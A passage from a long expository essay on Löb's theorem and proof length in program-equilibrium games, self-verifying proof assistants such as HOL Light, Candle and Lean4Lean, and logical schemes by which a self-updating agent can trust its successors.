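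A proof of Con(n) in T also gives little assurance to someone who doubts T. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who trusts only some theory weaker than PA and wants to know whether looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time. If the conjectures of Pudlák and others are right, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

### A match that nobody has settled

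Duclaux and colleagues found matches whose outcomes depend on the length of these consistency proofs. One is between DupocBot(k) and CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). CupodTrollBot defects if it finds such a proof and cooperates otherwise.

DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so a sound theory has no proof that it is. CupodTrollBot's search for such a proof therefore fails whatever the budget, and it cooperates. This means the sentence DupocBot tries to prove, "CupodTrollBot cooperates with me", is true. But it is true only because a search with budget k failed, and DupocBot must prove it within the same budget k. If a proof within that budget exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects against a cooperating opponent.

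If the theory had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot would defect. So a proof within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates can be extended, with only slightly more than k symbols in total, to a proof of Con(n) for n slightly below k, where Con(n) is the statement that the theory has no contradiction provable within n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols.

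The bounds in the table are too far apart to answer the question. When n is a million, n/log² n is about 2,500, ignoring the constant factor, while a polynomial upper bound could be a trillion or more. The bounds also use different measures of length. Pudlák counts the length of a text in which a proved line can be used any number of times, while Duclaux and colleagues count every symbol in a tree, where a result used twice must be derived twice. Pudlák warns that rewriting a proof as a tree can make it exponentially longer, so his upper bounds don't automatically apply to their system.

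Duclaux and colleagues paired 12 programs with one another, including each with itself. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings and showed that the other nine depend on questions of this kind. For those nine, they report what happens if no short certificate exists, label that choice a convention, and also give the result if one does exist.

The same question affects a PrudentBot that runs both of its searches in one theory with budget k. We saw that this program defects against its copy when its searches have no budget, because PA can't prove Con. With a budget, it needs only a limited form of Con, which is provable, and whether it cooperates depends on whether that proof fits within the budget.

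Duclaux and colleagues write that programs with budgets can turn only to a larger budget, not to a stronger system, which is true in their setup because every program searches in the same theory. A designer could instead let DupocBot search in T + Con while CupodTrollBot searches in T. As Pudlák observes, a theory that proves Con also proves Con(n) in about log n symbols, so DupocBot would find its proof once k was large enough. The difficulty would return if the opponent's failed search were also in T + Con.

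### Exchanging the two actions

In a match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k), each program searches for a proof about the result of the other's search. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed this match as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their own system, S, without estimating the length of any proof.

S is PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an extra axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. S also includes this axiom with the two constants swapped. Swapping the constants throughout a proof in S therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. So a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the sentence with the constants swapped does.

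A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, and exchanging the two constants doesn't change that number. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that computes its code number from the constants. Exchanging the constants then turns the expression for DupocBot into the expression for CupodBot.

DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Exchanging the actions turns this sentence into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is the sentence CupodBot tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates. This is impossible because S proves only true sentences. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

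This result holds for every budget, but it depends on S treating the two actions alike. If the axioms fixed cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, the exchanged proof might be invalid or longer, and this argument wouldn't determine the outcome of the match.

### Checking the results in Lean

This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong. Critch, Dennis and Russell also described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They gave an example in which it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against every opponent. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p ↔ □_k (p ∨ q). Adding a few symbols to a proof of p gives a proof of p ∨ q, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is therefore true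 for large k, whatever q is. The fixed-point method for GL gives the same answer for the version without a budget, since □(⊤ ∨ q) is a theorem.

To avoid such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues formalised their work in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Their code defines S, the length of its proofs, □_k and the programs, and builds on an existing Lean library for logic. The code has about 159,000 lines and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to develop. About 96,000 of those lines prove the degree-16 bound on E, where earlier work had relied on an assumption.

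The Lean code contains proofs of what the programs' searches would find, rather than running the searches. Each search is finite, but going through all the candidate proofs would take far too long. Some of the results, such as the one for DupocBot against CupodBot, hold for every budget. Others, such as the one for DupocBot against its copy, hold only above a threshold that nobody has calculated.

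The kernel can't check whether the definitions express what was intended. If the definition of proof length left out some symbols, Lean would still accept correct proofs about the wrong quantity. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a reader has to examine in order to trust the results. This is much less work than reading the whole development, though the reader also has to rely on the underlying library.

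### Language models as proof searchers

Agents based on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the Lean code, while the human authors designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. This is a practical example of the suggester and verifier arrangement described earlier, with the Lean kernel as the verifier.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a project presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured how much of this work a model can do without help. It includes nine programs written in Lean and hand-written proofs of what happens in each of the 45 possible pairings. Its pipeline of language-model agents takes a plain-English description of a strategy and produces a Lean-verified theorem about how the strategy behaves. Working on its own, the pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results.

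This is good evidence that automated search can handle short arguments about self-reference when a suitable library is available. The test was easier than research in one respect, because people had already proved all 45 results, so the pipeline was never looking for a proof that didn't exist. On a new match, there might be no proof to find, and we would learn little from the pipeline's failure because a language model may miss a short proof. An exhaustive search with budget k fails only when no proof exists within that budget.

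That difference would matter if someone tried to make DupocBot practical by replacing its exhaustive search with a language model and a proof checker. The new program would still never cooperate with a defector, provided the checker accepts only valid proofs in a sound theory. But the argument that DupocBot cooperates with its copy begins with □_k p(k) → p(k), which holds because DupocBot finds every proof within its budget. This isn't guaranteed for a program that might miss a proof, so two copies of the new program could both defect. Running the exhaustive search whenever the model fails would restore the guarantee, but then the program would have to finish that search before defecting against DefectBot, which would take far too long.

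## Proof assistants that verify their own logic

A program can let a language model search for proofs and still act safely if its proof checker is reliable. The checkers in everyday use belong to proof assistants such as Lean and HOL Light, and they sometimes have bugs. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, when the prover actually had a bug. Several groups have since used proof assistants to verify proof assistants, and their work is the best practical example of a reasoner checking reasoning like its own.

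### Three claims about a proof assistant

"This proof assistant is correct" combines three claims.

| Claim | How it can fail | Does Gödel's second theorem block a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is consistent | The axioms and rules allow a proof of ⊥ | Yes, if the proof uses only that logic |
| The program implements the logic | The code accepts a step that the rules forbid | No |
| The compiled code does what the program says | The compiler translates the program wrongly | No |

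Harrison gives examples of the first two failures from early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light. One version let users define a constant by an expression that depended on a type the constant didn't mention. A user could define c as "type α has exactly one element". The same c would then be true if α was a one-element type and false if it was a two-element type, so the logic was inconsistent. In other versions the logic was fine, but the code failed to rename variables when it should have.

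In the valve program's argument, the second and third claims support the first line. Gödel's theorem affects only the second line, the trust premise.

### HOL Light in HOL Light

Only HOL Light's kernel can create theorems. It consists of about 400 lines of OCaml code, with ten basic inference rules and three axioms, so verifying it is manageable.

Harrison described this kernel inside HOL Light and gave its formulas a meaning by assigning a set to each type and an element of that set to each term. The axiom of infinity, which states that a certain basic type has infinitely many elements, makes this difficult. If we model that type by the set of natural numbers, we also need the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. Each set is larger than the last, and HOL can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all.

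Harrison therefore proved two theorems:

- **HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.** One element is then enough for the basic type, so every type built from it is finite. All of these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL provides.
- **HOL with an extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.** The extra axiom supplies a set larger than the natural numbers, and larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, so few mathematicians would object to it.

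The first theorem weakens the logic being checked, and the second strengthens the logic that does the checking. The proofs are otherwise almost the same.

The first theorem leaves out the axiom of infinity, which most users need, but Harrison argues that it still covers the bugs people worry about. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and related systems involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without that axiom.

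In HOL, two variables can share the name x if they have different types. Suppose a function takes a truth value x and ignores it, returning another x of an unspecified type α. If a user replaces α by the type of truth values, the two variables would become identical, and the function would return its input. The kernel has to detect this and rename one of them. Its code for this is intricate, and Harrison was pleased to have finally proved it correct.

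A bug in HOL Light could have produced a false proof of HOL Light's correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would first appear in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but such different code that it is unlikely to have the same bug.

Harrison's proof covered a simplified kernel, without the rules for defining new constants and types. It also didn't model all of OCaml's behaviour. At the time, OCaml let programs change a text string after creating it, so outside code could change the names inside the kernel's terms. Harrison knew about this loophole, but his proof didn't rule it out.

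### From the logic to machine code

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), added the missing rules for definitions and verified an actual implementation of the kernel. They worked in HOL4, another member of the HOL family, and proved the result in three layers:

1. Every statement that the inference rules derive is true in every model of the axioms.
2. The kernel's functions, written in HOL4 to follow the OCaml code closely, produce only statements that the rules derive.
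3. Translations of these functions into CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition, behave in the same way. An automatic translator produces each translation along with a theorem that it is faithful.

The first layer is soundness, which is weaker than consistency. If the axioms contradicted each other, they would have no models, and every statement would trivially be true in every model. HOL can therefore prove that its rules are sound without violating Gödel's theorem. Proving consistency as well requires showing that a model exists.

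Harrison had added an axiom for this purpose, but Kumar and colleagues put the assumption in their theorem, which states that if there is a universe of sets that obeys the usual axioms and contains an infinite set, then HOL is consistent. For HOL without the axiom of infinity, they could construct the universe within HOL and needed no such assumption.

Proving the rules for definitions sound took a fair amount of work, about 400 lines for new types and 200 for new constants. Writing everything out precisely also helped Kumar and colleagues find several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL's meaning. ProofPower, another prover in the family, had had that description since the early 1990s, but nobody had proved anything from it.

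Their verified program was only a kernel. Candle is a complete prover, modelled on HOL Light, and extends the guarantee to the machine code that the processor runs. The latest full account of it is *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Candle's users write programs as they work, so it runs the CakeML compiler during use, and the proof has to cover the compiler too. According to CakeML, the current version of the compiler passes each program through eight intermediate languages.

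The theorem states that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that this covers only output on a special channel controlled by the kernel. A user's program could print "0 = 1 is a theorem" as ordinary text without making Candle's theorem false, so an agent that relies on Candle has to read results from the special channel.

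Candle's developers verified it in HOL4, so it hasn't yet verified itself. Kumar and colleagues suggested replaying the correctness proof in the verified prover, which they thought would come closer to true self-verification than any prover had. They also pointed out that this wouldn't guarantee the prover was correct, since a broken prover might accept an incorrect proof of its own correctness. For example, a checker that accepts every text would accept any such proof.

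### Milawa and replaceable checkers

Milawa is a proof assistant with a simpler, first-order logic. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved in HOL4 that the machine code running Milawa prints only true theorems. As Kumar and colleagues note, Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL, so HOL4 could prove this without any extra assumption about sets.

Milawa can also replace its own proof checker. A user who wants a faster checker, perhaps one that accepts larger steps, must first prove that every sentence provable under the new checker is also provable under the old one. In symbols, the user must prove □′φ → □φ for all φ, where □ means provable under the old checker and □′ means provable under the new one. This formula relates two kinds of provability rather than provability and truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the old checker from accepting a proof of it.

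However, the rule is safe only if the original logic can prove everything it proves to be provable. Saitou and Noguchi call this Kreisel's condition: if T proves □φ, then T proves φ. PA with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent but fails the condition, because it proves that it can prove every sentence. If it were the original logic, Milawa's rule would allow any new checker, even one that accepted every text. Milawa's logic can't rule out this failure for itself, but the soundness proof in HOL4 does.

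### Rocq and Lean

Rocq, known as Coq until 2025, and Lean treat proofs as programs. A sentence corresponds to a type, and a proof of the sentence is a program of that type, so their kernels are type checkers. To compare two types, a kernel may have to run the programs inside them, which works only if those programs terminate. Normalisation is the property that they always terminate.

The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) has verified a type checker for most of Rocq's core language in Rocq itself. Its developers assume normalisation, the property that every program finishes running, as an axiom. Normalisation implies consistency, because a proof of ⊥ would be a program whose type has no values, and if that program finished running, it would produce a value of that type. So by Gödel's second theorem, Rocq can't prove its own normalisation if it is consistent. Assuming normalisation, the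 developers can show that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. The verified version leaves out some features of Rocq, such as modules.

Verification of Lean started later. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes the first complete type checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, which is written in C++. The new checker is written in Lean, so Lean can be used to prove theorems about it, and Carneiro reported initial steps in that direction. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official checker. It is already useful as a second checker, because if a coding mistake lets a false theorem past one, the other will probably reject it. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, though, both could accept a proof of ⊥ even if neither had a coding mistake.

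| Project | Is the logic consistent? | Does the program implement it? | Does the proof reach machine code? | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | Proved, without definitions | Proved for a close model of the kernel | No | A larger set, or none if the axiom of infinity is removed |
| Kumar and colleagues | Proved | Proved for the kernel | No | A universe of sets with an infinite member |
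| Candle | Proved in the earlier work | Proved for the whole prover | Yes | The same |
| Milawa | Proved | Proved | Yes | None beyond HOL |
| MetaRocq | Follows from the assumption | Proved for most of the core language | No | Normalisation |
| Lean4Lean | Not proved | Initial steps | No | None made so far |

### Getting from "provable" to "true"

An agent that acts on proofs needs a consistent logic and a way to infer φ from □φ, the statement that φ is provable. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) presents a tool, built in HOL4 and motivated by self-replacing systems, that proves this step for a given sentence.

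Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 works, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic inside outer HOL. The earlier soundness theorem shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. But a model could interpret the symbol "safe" as something unrelated to tanks, so the tool constructs a model in which each inner symbol means the same as its outer counterpart.

The tool works through a sentence from the smallest parts upward. For the expression "x + 1", it proves that the inner expression's value in the model represents the outer value of x + 1. It then combines such results until it has one for the whole sentence. To handle user-defined words, it replays their definitions one by one and adjusts the model at each step. The tool has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof.

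The final theorem has the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ", and the tool can produce it even when φ is false. For example, it could do so for the claim that filling a full tank is safe, where Löb's theorem stopped the valve program. The tool can do this because outer HOL also assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Roughly, this is an uncountable size so large that no set of that size can be formed by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. This assumption is stronger than the tool needs, but set theorists have studied it thoroughly.

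Inner HOL doesn't have this assumption, so the theorem can't be used twice in a row. If we let proofs in inner HOL assume one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL must assume two, and each further level requires one more.

### Model polymorphism

For an operating system that can update itself but must never overwrite a certain file, one safe rule is to require a proof that each update protects the file and to check that the code that installs updates hasn't changed. Designers then need to justify the step from "provable" to "true" only once. If updates may also change that code, each version needs to justify this step for the next.

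Fallenstein and Kumar handle this with a technique called model polymorphism. Let LCA(t) mean that there is a tower of t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with whatever it installs, behaves safely through t updates. A version may install v only if it has a proof of this standard:

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

The tool proves that if v has such a proof, then

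for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

This conclusion is slightly weaker than the standard, since it needs one more cardinal for the same number of updates. Löb's theorem would prevent HOL from proving the full version in general. But the weaker one is enough to show that the initial version, v₀, meets the standard:

1. Ordinary verification of the code shows that v₀ behaves safely before any update, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
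2. Now assume LCA(t + 1), and suppose v₀ installs v. It must have had a proof that v meets the standard.
3. By the weaker conclusion, Safe(t, v) is true.
4. This applies to every v that v₀ can install, so Safe(t + 1, v₀) is true.

Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to account for. The standard therefore stays the same from one version to the next, and v₀ can approve an exact copy of itself. The valve program couldn't, because it required an unconditional guarantee.

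To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, someone still has to accept LCA(t) for every t. If the largest tower had five cardinals, the argument would guarantee safety through only five updates. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, provides a model in which all the towers exist. Set theorists regularly use this assumption, but HOL can't prove it.

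Fallenstein and Kumar automated the logical step but left building a self-updating system that uses it for future work. They also proposed a version of HOL that, like Milawa, could replace its own checker. Milawa requires that a new checker prove nothing the old one couldn't. The proposed version would require only that everything the new checker accepts is true, so it could approve a checker with additional axioms.

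### Checking Gödel's theorems in Lean

Computers have also checked the theorems that limit all these projects. Natarajan Shankar began this work in 1986 with the first incompleteness theorem. The second is harder because its proof needs the derivability conditions D1 to D3. Earlier computer-checked proofs of it took some of the necessary facts as axioms, or used a theory of finite sets in place of arithmetic.

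Saitou and Noguchi's paper of September 2026 presents Lean 4 proofs of both incompleteness theorems, carried out within arithmetic. It also proves Solovay's theorem, which links GL to provability in PA. To their knowledge, nobody had done either before. They finished the two incompleteness proofs in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025, and none of the code up to then was generated by AI.

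A direct approach would have involved three levels: Lean, a formal system T described in Lean, and T's description of its own proofs. Every fact about the innermost level would need a formal proof in T, written out in Lean. Saitou and Noguchi considered this impractical.

They instead used the completeness of first-order logic, by which T proves any sentence that is true in every structure satisfying T's axioms. To prove D2, for example, we take any such structure and suppose that it contains codes for proofs of φ → χ and of φ. We then construct a code for the combined proof of χ. Since the structure was arbitrary, T proves D2. We can use Lean's ordinary methods throughout and never have to write out the proof in T.

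The structure may contain the extra "numbers" described earlier, so the argument can use only facts that follow from T's axioms, and in particular only the forms of induction that T allows. The search tool Aesop confirms most of these restrictions automatically. Some formulas still have to be written out in full, including Con, because the second theorem is about that particular sentence.

This method shows that a proof in T exists but not how long it is, so it wouldn't provide the bounds on proof length that programs like DupocBot need.

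Saitou and Noguchi also checked that PA is consistent, which Lean can prove because its logic is much stronger than PA. Another of their results is that if T doesn't prove σ, adding σ to T as an axiom gives much shorter proofs of some sentences that T could already prove. No computable function limits how much shorter these proofs can be. If T is consistent, σ can be Con, so an agent that accepts its theory's consistency as an axiom may find proofs that would otherwise have been far too long to write down.

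## Weaker forms of trust in a successor

The valve program could not approve its copy because approval required the full trust premise, □safe(b) → safe(b), for a successor that reasons in the same theory. It may be able to approve a successor if this requirement is relaxed. The successor could reason in a weaker theory, the guarantee could cover a limited number of decisions, consistency could be stated differently, or a high probability could replace a proof.

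### A successor with a weaker theory

PA has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. Let W be a theory whose axioms are finitely many of PA's, including those of basic arithmetic. Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves Con(W) for every such W. The argument uses the partial truth definitions from the section on limited budgets. A proof in W may use sentences more complex than W's axioms, but a standard procedure called cut elimination converts it into a proof that doesn't. Every line then has limited complexity, so PA can prove that every line is true and therefore that none of them is 0=1.

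The same method shows that PA ⊢ □_W φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □_W means provability in W. Löb's theorem restricts which of these implications a theory can prove about its own provability, but W is a different theory from PA. So the valve program can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in W.

Let Iₙ be PA with induction restricted to formulas that start with "there is" and have at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers. These theories form a chain in which each proves that the one before it is consistent. Suppose safe(b) says that a simulated tank level stays below the brim at every future step. The program then only has to establish that its successor's theory is consistent. If safe(b) were false, a calculation would find a step where the level reaches the brim. The successor's theory could prove the result of that calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved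 safe(b).

1. The valve program reasons in PA, proves Con(I₃), and approves a successor that reasons in I₃.
2. That successor proves Con(I₂) and approves one that reasons in I₂.
3. The next proves Con(I₁) and approves one that reasons in I₁.
4. The last can't prove Con(I₁), so it can't approve a copy of itself. It can approve a successor with still less induction, but the theories soon become too weak to continue.

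The loss of strength is the smaller drawback. I₁ can prove that a program always halts only if the program could be rewritten using ordinary nested loops, each with a limit set before it starts. Most software for running tanks would meet that condition. The more serious drawback is that someone has to choose the number of handovers in advance. PA proves each I_n consistent separately, but it can't prove that all of them are. A contradiction in PA would use finitely many axioms and so would appear in some I_n, which means that proving every I_n consistent would also prove PA consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

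A designer who expects a thousand handovers can start with PA+1000. It proves PA+999 consistent, which proves PA+998 consistent, and so on down to PA, so every successor through the thousandth handover has at least the strength of PA. This is a good engineering solution if the designers trust the extra axioms. But after the thousandth handover, the program has to stop delegating or ask for help, and no program in the chain can approve a successor that would add a useful new axiom.

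### Can the chain go on forever?

Löb's theorem doesn't rule out an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory contains PA and proves the next one consistent. But it does prevent PA from proving that the sequence has this property.

Suppose PA did prove it, and let χ be the sentence "every theory on the list is inconsistent". Assume □χ. Each T_n contains PA, so it proves that T_{n+1} is inconsistent. It also proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, so T_n is inconsistent. Since this applies to every n, χ follows. PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ □χ → χ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ χ. Since PA proves only truths, every theory on the list is inconsistent.

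Endless lists of consistent theories nevertheless exist. One construction uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which almost all mathematicians believe to be consistent. Let T_n be PA with this extra axiom:

If ZF has a contradiction, and the smallest code of one is x, then PA+(x − n) is consistent.

If ZF is consistent, the axiom is trivially true because no such x exists. T_n can prove T_{n+1} consistent by considering two cases.

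- **ZF has a contradiction.** A calculation shows that x is larger than n. By the extra axiom, PA+(x − n) is consistent. That theory includes an axiom saying that PA+(x − n − 1) is consistent, which gives the extra axiom of T_{n+1}. So T_{n+1} is consistent too.
- **ZF has no contradiction.** If T_{n+1} were inconsistent, PA would refute its extra axiom, and would therefore prove that some PA+k is inconsistent. ZF proves everything PA does, and it also proves that every PA+k is consistent. ZF would then have a contradiction after all.

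A line of valve programs could use these theories forever without losing practical strength, since the theories differ only in an axiom that we expect never to matter. A machine can check every proof. But each program approves its successor because of what would follow from a contradiction in set theory, which is a strange basis for a chemical plant's safety. Each successor also has to use a different theory, so no program approves an exact copy of itself.

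### Counting down from an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism lets every program in the line use the same theory. The idea is to count down from a number that the theory never specifies. One way to set it up is to add a constant κ to PA, standing for some natural number, along with this axiom for every formula φ(x):

κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

Here □ means provability in the enlarged theory, which I'll call PA(κ). The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If κ is 1, they require φ(0) to be true whenever PA(κ) proves φ(κ). It is, because all the axioms are true when κ is 0. The same reasoning then works for 2, and so on.

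When φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → (□φ → φ). If PA(κ) could prove κ > 0, it could derive the full trust premise, □φ → φ. It can't prove κ > 0, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Let safe(b, n) mean that no tank overflows during act b or the next n decisions. The valve program carries out b only if PA(κ) proves safe(b, κ). To approve its copy, it has to prove safe(b, κ) in PA(κ), where b is the act of handing over.

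1. If κ is 0, only the handover itself has to be safe, and ordinary verification of the code can show this.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the copy next chooses some act b for which it has a proof of safe(b, κ).
3. By the axiom, safe(b, κ − 1) is true.
4. The copy's decision and the κ − 1 decisions after it make κ decisions in total, so the handover is safe for κ decisions.

The program can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, with the same theory and rule. Fallenstein and Kumar's model polymorphism has the same structure, but uses a tower of large cardinals instead of κ.

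The designers can see that PA(κ) is sound for every value of κ and conclude that no tank will ever overflow. The program can't draw that conclusion, because it proves safety only for κ decisions and can't prove that κ is at least 1.

The method also works much better for things to avoid than for things to achieve. Suppose a pipe needs flushing at some point, and the program's goal is to have it flushed within κ decisions. When κ is 0, a successor has no time left to do it, so the program can't justify delegating. If the designers relax the goal to "flushed, or κ decisions have passed", the procrastination paradox returns, because every program in the line can leave the flushing to the next.

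### Arithmetic without free multiplication

Dan Willard has studied theories that prove their own consistency. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) lists his papers on them going back to 1993. The usual construction adds an axiom stating that the theory, including the axiom itself, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but Willard found theories that stay consistent after the addition.

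Willard's theories do so by giving up a fact that PA proves, namely that any two numbers have a product. They treat "x times y is z" as a relation between three numbers and don't prove that such a z exists for every x and y. They can still prove that 7 × 8 is 56. His later systems also prove that any two numbers have a sum.

Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. A theory with unrestricted multiplication can therefore give a short proof that enormous numbers exist, and the derivability conditions need large numbers to code proofs about proofs. With addition alone, the theory can't prove that all the necessary codes exist, so Löb's argument fails.

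Willard's result for theories with addition also depends on how the theory reasons. It concerns tableau proofs, which break formulas into their parts much like the procedure for GL. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) shows that the exception disappears if every sentence of the form "A or not A" is a logical axiom. With those axioms, a proof can split into cases on any sentence. This has much the same effect as using lemmas, which can make proofs enormously shorter. The guarantee would not cover a successor that uses lemmas, as every practical prover does.

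Pakhomov presented a different kind of exception in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019). It uses ordinary proofs, so it doesn't depend on the restriction to tableaux. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) explains that the theory is an extremely weak theory of sets with one additional function, not a version of arithmetic.

The valve program might be able to do without free multiplication in the plant itself. If flow rates never exceed 100 and times never exceed 1,000, the theory can prove that all the products it needs exist. But proofs about software usually have to cover inputs of every length. A consistency proof also doesn't establish the trust premise by itself. The program still has to show that any overflow could be turned into a proof that the overflow happens, which is harder when it can't assume that large codes exist. I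 don't think a practical agent would accept these limits just to prove its own consistency.

### Consistency one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov keeps PA as it is and argues that it already proves its own consistency. He thinks Con is the wrong sentence to express that consistency. David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a central aim of logic in the 1920s, took consistency to mean that each particular derivation is free of contradiction. If C(n) is the statement that n is not the code of a proof of ⊥, Hilbert's claim becomes the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. Con is instead the single sentence ∀x C(x), and in some structures that satisfy PA's axioms, x also ranges over extra "numbers" that don't code any real proof.

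PA proves each C(n) by calculation, but Artemov agrees that this isn't enough, because it doesn't show within PA that all of these proofs exist. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, asks for two things: a mechanical recipe s that turns any n into a proof of C(n), and a single proof in PA that the recipe always works. Together they form a selector proof:

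PA ⊢ ∀x (s(x) codes a proof in PA of C(x)).

The recipe uses the result about weaker successors. Given a derivation D, it does the following:

1. Find the finite list of axioms W that D uses.
2. Write out PA's proof of Con(W).
3. Conclude that D doesn't end in ⊥.

PA proves that these steps succeed for every D. The whole selector proof is a finite text that a program can check. Artemov points out that mathematicians already accept this format elsewhere. A textbook proof that X implies ¬¬X for every formula X gives a recipe for proving each instance, and the reader has to see that the recipe always works.

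This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem. In the notation of the section on quantifiers, Artemov proves ∀x □C(x), while the theorem rules out a proof in PA of ∀x C(x). *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) shows that the theorem also rules out compact selector proofs. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs it produces use one finite list of PA's axioms. For any such list, PA proves that every C(x) derivable from it is true, so a compact selector proof would yield Con. Artemov's isn't compact, because more complicated derivations need more axioms.

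The objections concern how strong ∀x □C(x) is. Richard Kimberly Heck calls it "Artemov consistency" and shows that a theory weaker than PA proves it for every theory that contains basic arithmetic, including PA with the added axiom 0=1. If such a theory is inconsistent, it proves everything, including every C(n). If it is consistent, every C(n) is true, and the theory can prove each one by calculation. The formula holds in both cases, so proving it doesn't show whether the theory is consistent.

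Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that he had discussed this formula only to reject it and that his real proposal was different. Heck (2019), in the same exchange, answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of the same formula. Timothy Chow (2019) doubted that the idea was new and, in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, compared it to the familiar fact that ZF proves that each finite list of its own axioms has a model.

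*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) makes the weakness precise by showing that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory S exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, so is S". When S is T itself, this is a tautology. The notion still has some content when S is a different theory. PA has no selector proof that PA+1 is consistent, but it does have one for certain proper extensions of PA. Gadsby takes no position on whether Artemov's definition of consistency is the right one.

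Artemov answers that the recipe must come from a genuine argument, and he gives an example of a fake one. If x codes a proof of ⊥, the fake recipe uses that contradiction to prove C(x), and otherwise it proves C(x) by calculation. PA verifies this recipe too, and a proof checker also accepts it. Only a person can tell it from the real one. Artemov replies that the traditional approach also needs human judgement, since someone has to decide that Con expresses consistency and Rosser's version doesn't. That seems fair to me as a point about definitions.

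This doesn't help the valve program approve its copy, though. To do that, the program has to rule out that the copy will ever find a proof that filling a full tank is safe. ∀x □C(x) means that for every text, PA can prove that the text isn't a contradiction. To conclude that no text is a contradiction, the program also needs □C(x) → C(x), which is reflection again.

Artemov (2026) also says that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. It does so for a system that certifies each derivation as it appears, but it does not help a system that must decide in advance whether to trust future proofs.

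### Knowing one's own probabilities

The remaining approaches replace proof with probability. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. The theorem's proof fails because probabilistic belief can violate D2. If "believes" means "gives a probability of at least 0.9", an agent may believe A and believe A → B, yet give B a probability of only 0.8.

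Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a principle for an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Let P be the agent's probabilities. For all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

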